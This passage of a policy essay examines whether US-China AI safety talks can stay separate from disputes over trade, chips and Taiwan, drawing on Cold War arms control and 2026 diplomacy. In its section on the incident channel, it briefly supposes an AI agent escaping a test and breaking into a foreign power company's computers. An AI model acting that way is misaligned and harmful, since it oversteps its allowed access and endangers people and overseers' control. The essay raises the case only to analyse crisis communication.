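Thomas shows what happens when companies cannot tell cheating from bad luck. Suppose the frontier and military agreements each have a one-in-four chance of breaking down over a false alarm. If they are linked, a breakdown in one also ends the other.

| | Both survive | One survives | Neither survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agreements | 9 in 16 | 6 in 16 | 1 in 16 |
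| Linked agreements | 9 in 16 | 0 | 7 in 16 |

The frontier agreement's chance of survival falls from 75 to 56 percent. False alarms are a particular danger with AI because neither government can easily see what the other is training.

A quarrel can also come from outside AI. If disputes over trade, Taiwan or anything else have a 30 percent chance each year of suspending a linked deal, the deal has a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of running five years without interruption. The prospect of such a quarrel weakens the deal even before one occurs. If the deal has a 70 percent chance of surviving each year, and any suspension is permanent, a δ of 0.8 is effectively 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7). The factor then drops from 4 to about 1.3, so the threatened loss on the frontier limit is only 6.4, less than the temptation of 10. Cheating on the limit becomes the better choice once the outside risk exceeds about 17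 percent a year.

*Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2019) compares linked agreements with "ringfenced" ones, which states can leave one at a time. In its model, each country learns after signing whether an agreement has turned out well or badly for it, and may then leave. Suppose each of two agreements has an 80 percent chance of turning out well for a country, and a good outcome is worth 10.

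| Cost of a bad outcome | Value of two separate agreements | Value of one linked agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 8 | 12.8 | 12.3 |
| 12 | 12.8 | 8.2 |

When a bad outcome means a loss of 4, linkage helps because a country stays in the linked agreement for its good half, which benefits its partner. When the loss is 12, the good half no longer makes up for the bad half, so a bad outcome on either issue ends both agreements. Long and colleagues conclude that linkage is better only under rather demanding conditions. In a later paper, *Take one or more at a time*, Stähler and Vaaßen (2025) find that separate agreements become relatively more attractive when one shock affects several issues or countries at once, as a crisis over Taiwan would.

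Two countries that suspend climate talks for three months can resume more or less where they left off, but three months without inspectors in data centers would give a state with 100,000 chips time for three training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A frontier agreement would therefore be fragile, however sound its other terms, unless inspections continued through diplomatic crises.

### Kissinger's linkage and the SALT talks

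The best-known attempt at linkage tied the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union to other Cold War disputes. Soviet leaders tried it first, delaying arms talks in President Johnson's last two years by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East, according to the State Department's history. In August 1968, on the eve of the announcement that talks would begin, Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson postponed them.

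President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted Soviet help in Vietnam and the Middle East before they would commit to arms talks, a policy known as linkage. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that in February 1969 a department specialist judged that the Soviets were interested in negotiating but "uneasy as to the real meaning of linkage". The talks opened that November while the war in Vietnam went on. Linkage had delayed them by most of a year and brought little visible help from Moscow.

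The hardest test came in spring 1972, when North Vietnam launched an all-out offensive weeks before Nixon was due in Moscow. American bombers struck Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, accidentally hitting four Soviet merchant ships, and in May the US Navy mined the harbor. Nixon knew he was risking the summit, and wrote in a memo to Kissinger that the Nixon Foundation quotes in *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018) that "we cannot let the Soviet Summit be the primary consideration in making this decision."

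Soviet leaders received him anyway, although they had reason to cancel. They wanted trade and recognition as an equal nuclear power, and they worried about Nixon's opening to China that February. In the terms of the worked example, the yearly loss from a collapse was large. Nixon was willing to lose the summit over the war, but it went ahead because Soviet leaders refused to link the two.

The SALT agreements froze some kinds of offensive nuclear forces for five years and restricted missile defenses indefinitely (*Nixon and Arms Control*, University of Virginia Press). An official history, *United States-Soviet Summits 1972-1979*, calls the summit's results a "substantial achievement marred by considerable confusion." Kieninger argues in *Diverting the Arms Race* that the five-year freeze also spurred the arms race. It capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile,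 so both countries added warheads. A limit on training compute could similarly push rivals toward better algorithms.

Nixon and Kissinger then lost control of linkage. They had promised Moscow normal trade terms as a reward for good behavior abroad, but in 1974 Congress made those terms depend on whether the Soviet Union let its citizens emigrate, a condition that mainly concerned Soviet Jews. Quiet diplomacy had already helped raise Jewish emigration from about 400 in 1968 to nearly 35,000 in 1973. Moscow saw the public condition as interference in its internal affairs and rejected the trade agreement, and emigration fell. If an American president offered China chips in return for restraint, Congress could likewise add its own conditions.

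The Carter administration was divided over linkage. In 1978 the Soviet Union sent weapons and advisers to Ethiopia, which was fighting Somalia over the Ogaden region. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, wanted to slow the second round of SALT in response. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, wanted to keep arms control separate from rivalry in Africa. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. Six months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote. The Senate never ratified the treaty.

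Even so, both countries largely respected its limits until 1986. Each could check the other's compliance by satellite, even when relations were poor. Countries could not check compliance with a cap on training compute this way.

### Rules at sea and the smallpox campaign

Other Cold War agreements lasted through repeated crises. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and each country's aircraft flew low over the other's ships. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, each navy promised to keep clear of the other's formations, to stop aiming its guns and missiles at the other's ships in mock attacks, and to signal dangerous maneuvers in advance. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints.

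The meetings continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, and again after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people. When a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany in 1985, the quarrel delayed that year's meeting but did not end the agreement.

Both navies faced the danger every day, so both would have been worse off immediately if the rules had lapsed. The rules did not require either side to give up ships or weapons, which kept m close to zero. Naval officers also handled complaints among themselves, much as Spagnolo recommends, and politicians had few occasions to make a political point. But the agreement could not stop a collision that one side wanted. In 1988, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

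The two countries also worked together against smallpox. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the World Health Organization's campaign through its decisive decade. The last natural case appeared in Somalia in October 1977, during the Ogaden war, which soon caused trouble for SALT II. The war made eradication harder, but neither superpower withdrew from the campaign.

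Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much reason to link smallpox eradication to their other disputes. The World Health Organization ran the campaign, so neither government could embarrass the other by walking out, and a country free of smallpox was no threat to anyone. However, the campaign was not completely separate from military competition. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program who later moved to the United States, the Soviet military was producing smallpox as a weapon at the time. The two governments' cooperation helped eliminate the disease, but eradication also made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating their people.

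### Beijing's suspensions

The United States and China have recently had less success keeping issues apart. In 2021, John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, called climate a "standalone" issue that Washington would keep apart from its disputes with Beijing. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, rejected the idea, telling Kerry that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert.

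Beijing acted on this view on August 5, 2022, days after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate and counternarcotics.

| Contact | When it resumed | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | November 2022 | 3 months |
| Defense policy talks | January 2024 | 17 months |
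| Cooperation against narcotics | January 2024 | 18 months |
| Talks on safety at sea | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Talks between regional commanders | September 2024 | 25 months |

None of these subjects had caused the quarrel. Beijing seems to have chosen things that Washington wanted more than Beijing did. It left trade with the United States alone, although restricting trade would have been a far more powerful threat, and trade in goods between the two countries reached a record that year. A state that wants to punish its rival at little harm to itself will suspend whatever the rival values more. If one government fears an AI catastrophe much more than the other does, the other can use that fear to put pressure on it, and a separate track on AI safety becomes an obvious target for suspension.

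The American-Chinese talks on safety at sea dealt with many of the same issues as the Soviet agreement but turned out very differently. The Soviet navy operated around the world and ran the same risks as the American navy. Most dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces, however, happen near China, and Chinese officials have argued that safety rules would make it easier for American ships and aircraft to operate there. Beijing saw some danger as useful because it discouraged the Americans from coming. China might view some AI safety measures as it viewed those rules if it believed they mainly made American systems safe enough to use.

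In July 2024, Beijing also suspended arms control talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023, their first in nearly five years. China had several hundred nuclear warheads and the United States several thousand, so Beijing had little to gain from openness about its forces and lost little by suspending the talks. Four months later, with regular talks still not possible, the two presidents issued their Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which was short and which neither side had to verify.

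### The agreements that nobody remembers

These cases are a poor guide to how often separation works. Suppose rivals set up 100 separate tracks and 20 of them last a decade. If historians write about all 20 but only 10 of the 80 that collapsed, a reader will see 20 successes in 30 cases, a rate of 67 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent. Poast avoided this mistake for alliances by searching out failed negotiations. A similar count of separate tracks between rivals, including those that collapsed, would be more useful than another account of a famous one.

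Governments also choose which subjects to treat separately, and they tend to choose those where neither side can gain much advantage over the other. The Incidents at Sea agreement and the smallpox campaign show that enemies can cooperate on such subjects for decades. They provide little evidence about a limit on frontier AI development, which would directly affect cyber operations and AI research. SALT is a closer match because it limited weapons both sides cared about, and its history was much more troubled.

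### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025) would stop trying to separate the military and economic contests. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, they accept that the best general models will bring both kinds of power, and propose that the United States and China build those models together.

Goldstein and Salib argue that an AI race is dangerous because the loser might face an opponent with unbeatable weapons. A state that fell behind would therefore be tempted to attack before the leader finished. They also reject disarmament, because a country that gives up advanced AI loses new medicines and economic growth, whereas one that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals.

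Their solution relies on the fact that using software does not use it up. If the United States gave China a copy of its best model, China would catch up at almost no cost and the United States would still have the model. But either country could hand over a second-rate model and keep a better one secret, so Goldstein and Salib want a joint laboratory that is the best in the world. Anyone with access to its models would then know they are at the frontier. The laboratory would combine a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investment into it. Each country would get its own version of every model, and the two would divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

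In the spillover model, this plan reduces m to about zero, because neither state gains a lead. It is also an extreme form of Tan's remedy, in which a follower with a large enough share of the prize has no reason to race. Suppose the laboratory brings each country benefits worth 5 and carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −100 to each. Each country then expects −5, which is better than the −20 of a race but worse than the 0 of joint restraint. If having no rival let the laboratory work carefully enough to cut that chance to 4 percent, each would expect 1, and the plan would be better than restraint too. Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to manage risks more responsibly, but it would also have a reason to hurry, because it would have to stay ahead of every other developer.

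The division of computing power would probably be the hardest part for Washington to accept. If the two countries split all the AI computing power they control equally, each would have about 40 percent of the world's total, so the United States would have to transfer three times as much as China has now. Goldstein and Salib write that peace requires only "giving up a shot at ruling the world", but the United States would also give up its chip controls and its lead.

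Secret projects would still be a problem with a joint laboratory. A member could start at the frontier by copying the newest shared model and improving it in secret, whereas a cheater under a ban on large training runs has to build a forbidden model from what it already has. Goldstein and Salib would answer that the joint laboratory's researchers and chips would outmatch any secret rival. That may be true if both governments put nearly all their resources into it, but each would need to confirm that the other had done so, which would again require counting chips and searching for hidden data centers.

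Equally capable models would not give countries equal power, because one country might deploy them faster or more widely. Countries would still compete over drones, factories and customers, as Goldstein and Salib's two national versions would allow. Goldstein and Salib are also too quick to dismiss restraint, since a country that held back would give up the extra benefits of better models but would still have AI.

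A joint laboratory would also be more vulnerable to unrelated disputes than any other arrangement, because everything would depend on one institution. If a crisis over Taiwan closed it, both countries would keep copies of its latest model, so neither would be far behind in software. The chips would stay in whichever country housed them, and each side's researchers would know most of what the other's knew. The two governments would then race from a more advanced starting point, with less time to negotiate before the systems became dangerous.

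## US–China talks on AI as a test of separation

Since 2024, US and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI while their governments fought over tariffs, chips and Taiwan. Although the two countries have attempted nothing as ambitious as a joint laboratory, this record allows a rough test of separation. If the safety talks are separate from these disputes, a new chip control should not change whether officials meet, what they discuss or what they agree. If they are linked, disputes should lead to cancelled meetings or to requests for chips in return for safety commitments.

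### Geneva and Lima in 2024

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Beforehand, American officials told reporters that US controls on technology exports were not open to negotiation. The talks went ahead even though the Biden administration announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods the same day. The Chinese delegation raised chips anyway and, by Beijing's account, protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, while the Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

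The Geneva meeting went ahead despite the tariffs. The tariffs may have contributed to the lack of a second round, but the American election that November could explain it just as well.

In the same month, American officials publicly asked China to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain and France already had. Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement that November, even though Beijing had suspended arms control talks in July over Taiwan. Sixteen days after Lima, Washington restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need and added about 140 more organizations to its trade blacklist. Beijing responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Neither government withdrew from the statement, which required almost nothing of either.

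### A truce brings AI back

AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing on May 13–15, 2026. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) say the visit brought AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue" and call the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. They link this progress to "strategic stability", the two leaders' new formula for the whole relationship.

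CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) gives a less flattering explanation of the formula. On this reading, Xi wanted to extend the trade-war truce, prevent new tariffs and export controls, and get Washington to restrain Taiwan.

Under both interpretations, the AI talks depend on the wider relationship. The two countries held no publicly known AI talks in 2025, when they fought a tariff war, and resumed them only once relations had improved. A separate track would have continued through the tariff war, as the Soviet and American naval meetings did after the invasion of Afghanistan. But the change of American president could also explain the gap, since the Trump administration had its own views on AI and had to appoint its own officials.

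### A week of talks in September

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, became the main American negotiator on AI risks, although he had openly worried about the US position relative to China. In June, he said the greatest danger was China taking the lead in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

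On September 20, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the meeting as consultations on economic and trade issues and mentions AI only in its last sentence.

Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to a formal dialogue on AI with an emergency line for incidents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He hoped they would reach a common understanding of the main risks, such as runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups. He blamed OpenAI's managers for the Hugging Face incident and said that AI laboratories could slow their research at any time. He treated slowing down as a decision for companies and did not propose that the two governments agree on it. In the same interview, he confirmed that the talks had also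 covered the trade truce, which was then due to expire on November 10.

Xi and Trump met at the White House four days later. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese account of their conversation, in which Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other." Trump had written hours earlier that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi's public remarks do not support Trump's claim about China very well, since he called for joint efforts to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Xi's remark about guarding against each other is also a complaint, presumably about US restrictions on selling chips to China.

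### Two texts of one agreement

The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel at the end of Xi's visit, each in its own words. The American text is in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the Chinese text comes from the State Council, China's cabinet. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

| | American text | Chinese text |
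|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The two governments' accounts differ most visibly in what they call the technology, but this difference matters least. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and Berkowitz reports that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to use it. The Chinese government's English text still says "AI". The text does not limit the dialogue on the risks and benefits of "SI" to the most extreme danger or exclude ordinary competition, though a reader who knows the researchers' sense of "superintelligence"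 might suppose it did. The dialogue could cover runaway agents, but it could equally cover self-driving cars or the sale of office software.

The name also makes later statements ambiguous. When Trump said in November that he and Xi had discussed SI, he may have meant AI in general or only systems beyond human ability.

Neither passage commits a government to limit training, delay a release or admit an inspector. Within days of the White House announcing the dialogue, Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the talks but said they must not "drift toward global governance," according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

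### What an alert could do

The incident channel is the most concrete result. The United States had proposed alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan also reports. The fact sheet does not define an incident. By mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

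Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for an attack. A prompt call from Washington could prevent retaliation, and would do Washington little harm beyond embarrassment. Both countries would benefit, and neither would have to slow its AI development.

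But an attacker would also want to call its attack an accident. Suppose that of every 100 such intrusions, 10 are accidents and 90 are deliberate. If Washington reports every accident but also passes off 9 of its attacks as accidents, Beijing receives 19 alerts, of which 10 are true. If Washington passes off half of its attacks, Beijing receives 55 alerts, of which only 18 percent are true, and an alert would do little to reassure it. The channel's usefulness therefore depends on how the two countries behave in cyber operations, where frontier models bring a large advantage. Washington could prove that an intrusion was accidental by handing over the agent's records, but those records might reveal how the model works.

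*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) also reports a separate agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications. An AI accident that looks like an attack would concern both the officials running the AI channel and those handling military crises, so someone would have to decide in advance which of them should answer the call.

### The exchange due in November

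On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations, a private group in New York, that he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that the Americans would make superintelligence a focus of talks with China during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

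Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks. The article also covers trade, drugs, online fraud and Taiwan, but does not mention a session of the AI dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) relays an NBC interview in which Trump said that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This is thin evidence of a result, because BigGo Finance is an aggregator and Xinhua's account contains no such agreement.

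Five days later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next exchange as set for November. By early December the deadline in both texts had passed, and there was no public sign that officials had held a separate session. Neither government had named anyone who led one or published a result. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. In that case Trump and Xi led it, and they agreed that some guardrails would be desirable.

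The new Board of Trade, which the two governments set up after the May summit, has made more visible progress than the AI dialogue. It held its first meeting by video on November 13, and its working group on agriculture was due to meet soon afterwards, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It also has a published target of lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The AI dialogue has no publicly known meeting, working group or target of this kind.

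### Who runs the talks

Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in Geneva, and China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. In 2026 the economic negotiators took over. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry announced the New York meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, a description that leaves out the Geneva talks.

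Bessent and He negotiate over tariffs, the trade truce and AI incidents, sometimes on the same day, which is nearly the opposite of Spagnolo's advice to give related issues to separate, independent agencies. Bessent also speaks for Washington on supply chains, and in June he threatened retaliation against any country that used them as a weapon. Someone in that position can see every opportunity to trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. In his November speech, he presented the AI dialogue together with the boards for trade and investment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

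Unlike the Geneva delegations, Bessent and He have direct access to their leaders and many occasions to meet. A hotline probably needs such access more than technical expertise. But the dialogue has no visible schedule of its own, so a breakdown in the trade talks could leave it without a meeting even if neither side wanted to suspend it.

### New chip controls in the same weeks

On November 16, Washington announced tighter restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, closing a gap in the older export controls. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's chips could still rent time on them in a data center in another country, because the chips never entered China. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the new rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing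 power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met.

The rule directly affects frontier development. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely. If a company releases a model every six months, its best model is three months old on average. Yearly releases raise that average to six months. The change would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as good on release day as before.

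The United States is in effect slowing frontier AI development in China without China's consent and without slowing its own. This could make a later agreement harder to reach, because Beijing may see a proposed cap on training compute as another chip control presented as a safety measure. Governments friendly to China already make this argument. Roytburg reports that Pakistan's representative told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries.

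Congress may go further than the administration in restricting chip exports. The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) that, as of December 3, lawmakers were considering stricter controls in the annual defense bill. Such a law would be hard for a president to trade away, as Nixon and Kissinger found when Congress attached its own condition to Soviet trade.

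Beijing's public response was mild. Xi criticized protectionism in a speech the day before the meeting, and the dispute over Chinese rare earth supplies remained unresolved. But he met Trump at the airport, which he had done for no other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. In Xinhua's account of their conversation, he asked both sides to address each other's economic concerns and did not mention chips.

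### Is anyone trading chips for safety?

Public accounts of the talks do not describe an explicit bargain, such as chips in return for inspections. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg, and the same few officials handled both subjects. But a request made in the same week is weaker evidence of a link than an offer to trade one for the other would be.

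Chinese officials and state media link US export controls to cooperation on AI in their arguments. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (November 12, 2026) accuses Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. It argues that cooperation should come first and competition should be kept within bounds, and it calls on the United States not to politicize technical questions or form blocs. The editorial treats chip controls as a sign of bad faith but still supports the dialogue.

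Events in November also suggest that neither side was bargaining this way, at least openly. Washington tightened its controls without a Chinese concession on safety, and Xi kept calling for coordination. Private offers could have failed without becoming public. The rule may also be why no separate session of the dialogue seems to have taken place, but no published account makes that connection, and the simpler explanation may be that nobody had organized one.

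### Opposing readings

Some analysts think rivalry prevents the talks from achieving much. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Other analysts in the same article thought modest steps could lead to deeper ties. Analysts cited by CBS News saw no major breakthrough in September but valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating.

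These views are compatible for now, but there is disagreement about whether small steps lead to larger ones. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two governments may want to begin with farm trade because it is easier than AI or chips, and that early results can build trust. On this view, linkage helps the safety talks. The opposing view is that trust built on farm trade will not survive a serious dispute over chips. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could test the détente.

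Chinese officials tend to describe AI safety as part of the wider US–China relationship. At the New York dinner where Bessent spoke, Ambassador Xie Feng asked both countries to make cooperation the main theme and handle their differences properly, and he listed technology alongside trade and culture as areas for more cooperation. His remarks were gentler than Wang Yi's about the oasis and the desert, but both imply that safety cooperation depends on good relations. If so, it has no special protection when relations worsen.

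In the Caixin article, legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes the more specific proposal that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is related, but it would not require any company to use them. A shared testing requirement could delay the release of a profitable model, so negotiating one would begin to show whether either government would accept such delays.

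### How much a short record can show

Suppose an observer initially thinks the AI talks are equally likely to be separate from other disputes or linked to them. Suppose also that each serious dispute has a 5 percent chance of interrupting the talks if they are separate and a 30 percent chance if they are linked. If the talks continue uninterrupted through four such disputes, the observer's estimate of the chance that they are separate should rise from 50 to 77 percent.

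| What happened in four quarrels | Chance that a quarrel interrupts linked talks | Chance that the talks are separate |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 30% | 77% |
| No interruption | 10% | 55% |
| One interruption | 30% | 29% |

The middle row is probably the most relevant. In the past, Beijing suspended talks that Washington wanted more than Beijing did. In 2026 Xi has publicly been more eager than Trump, who has said he wants to leave AI alone. Suspending the dialogue would therefore put little pressure on Trump, and even a government that links issues freely might not bother. If linked talks have only a 10 percent chance of being interrupted, the dialogue's survival is very weak evidence of whether it is linked or separate.

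As the last row shows, the result depends heavily on why the second Geneva round and the November session apparently did not happen. The evidence favors linkage if a quarrel over trade or chips prevented either meeting, but not if the cause was an election or poor organization.

The talks have also required very little of either government so far. Neither has had to delay a model, leave chips idle or let the other's inspectors into a data center, so it is still unknown what either would do if restraint meant giving up an advantage. The talks do show that the two governments can discuss AI accidents while one of them is cutting off the other's supply of chips, which is roughly what Knight and Singer's more modest proposals require.

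Stronger evidence may come soon. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the extended trade truce runs out on January 10, 2027. If Congress passes the stricter chip controls and Beijing still sends officials to an AI session with a separate agenda, the case for a separate track will be stronger.
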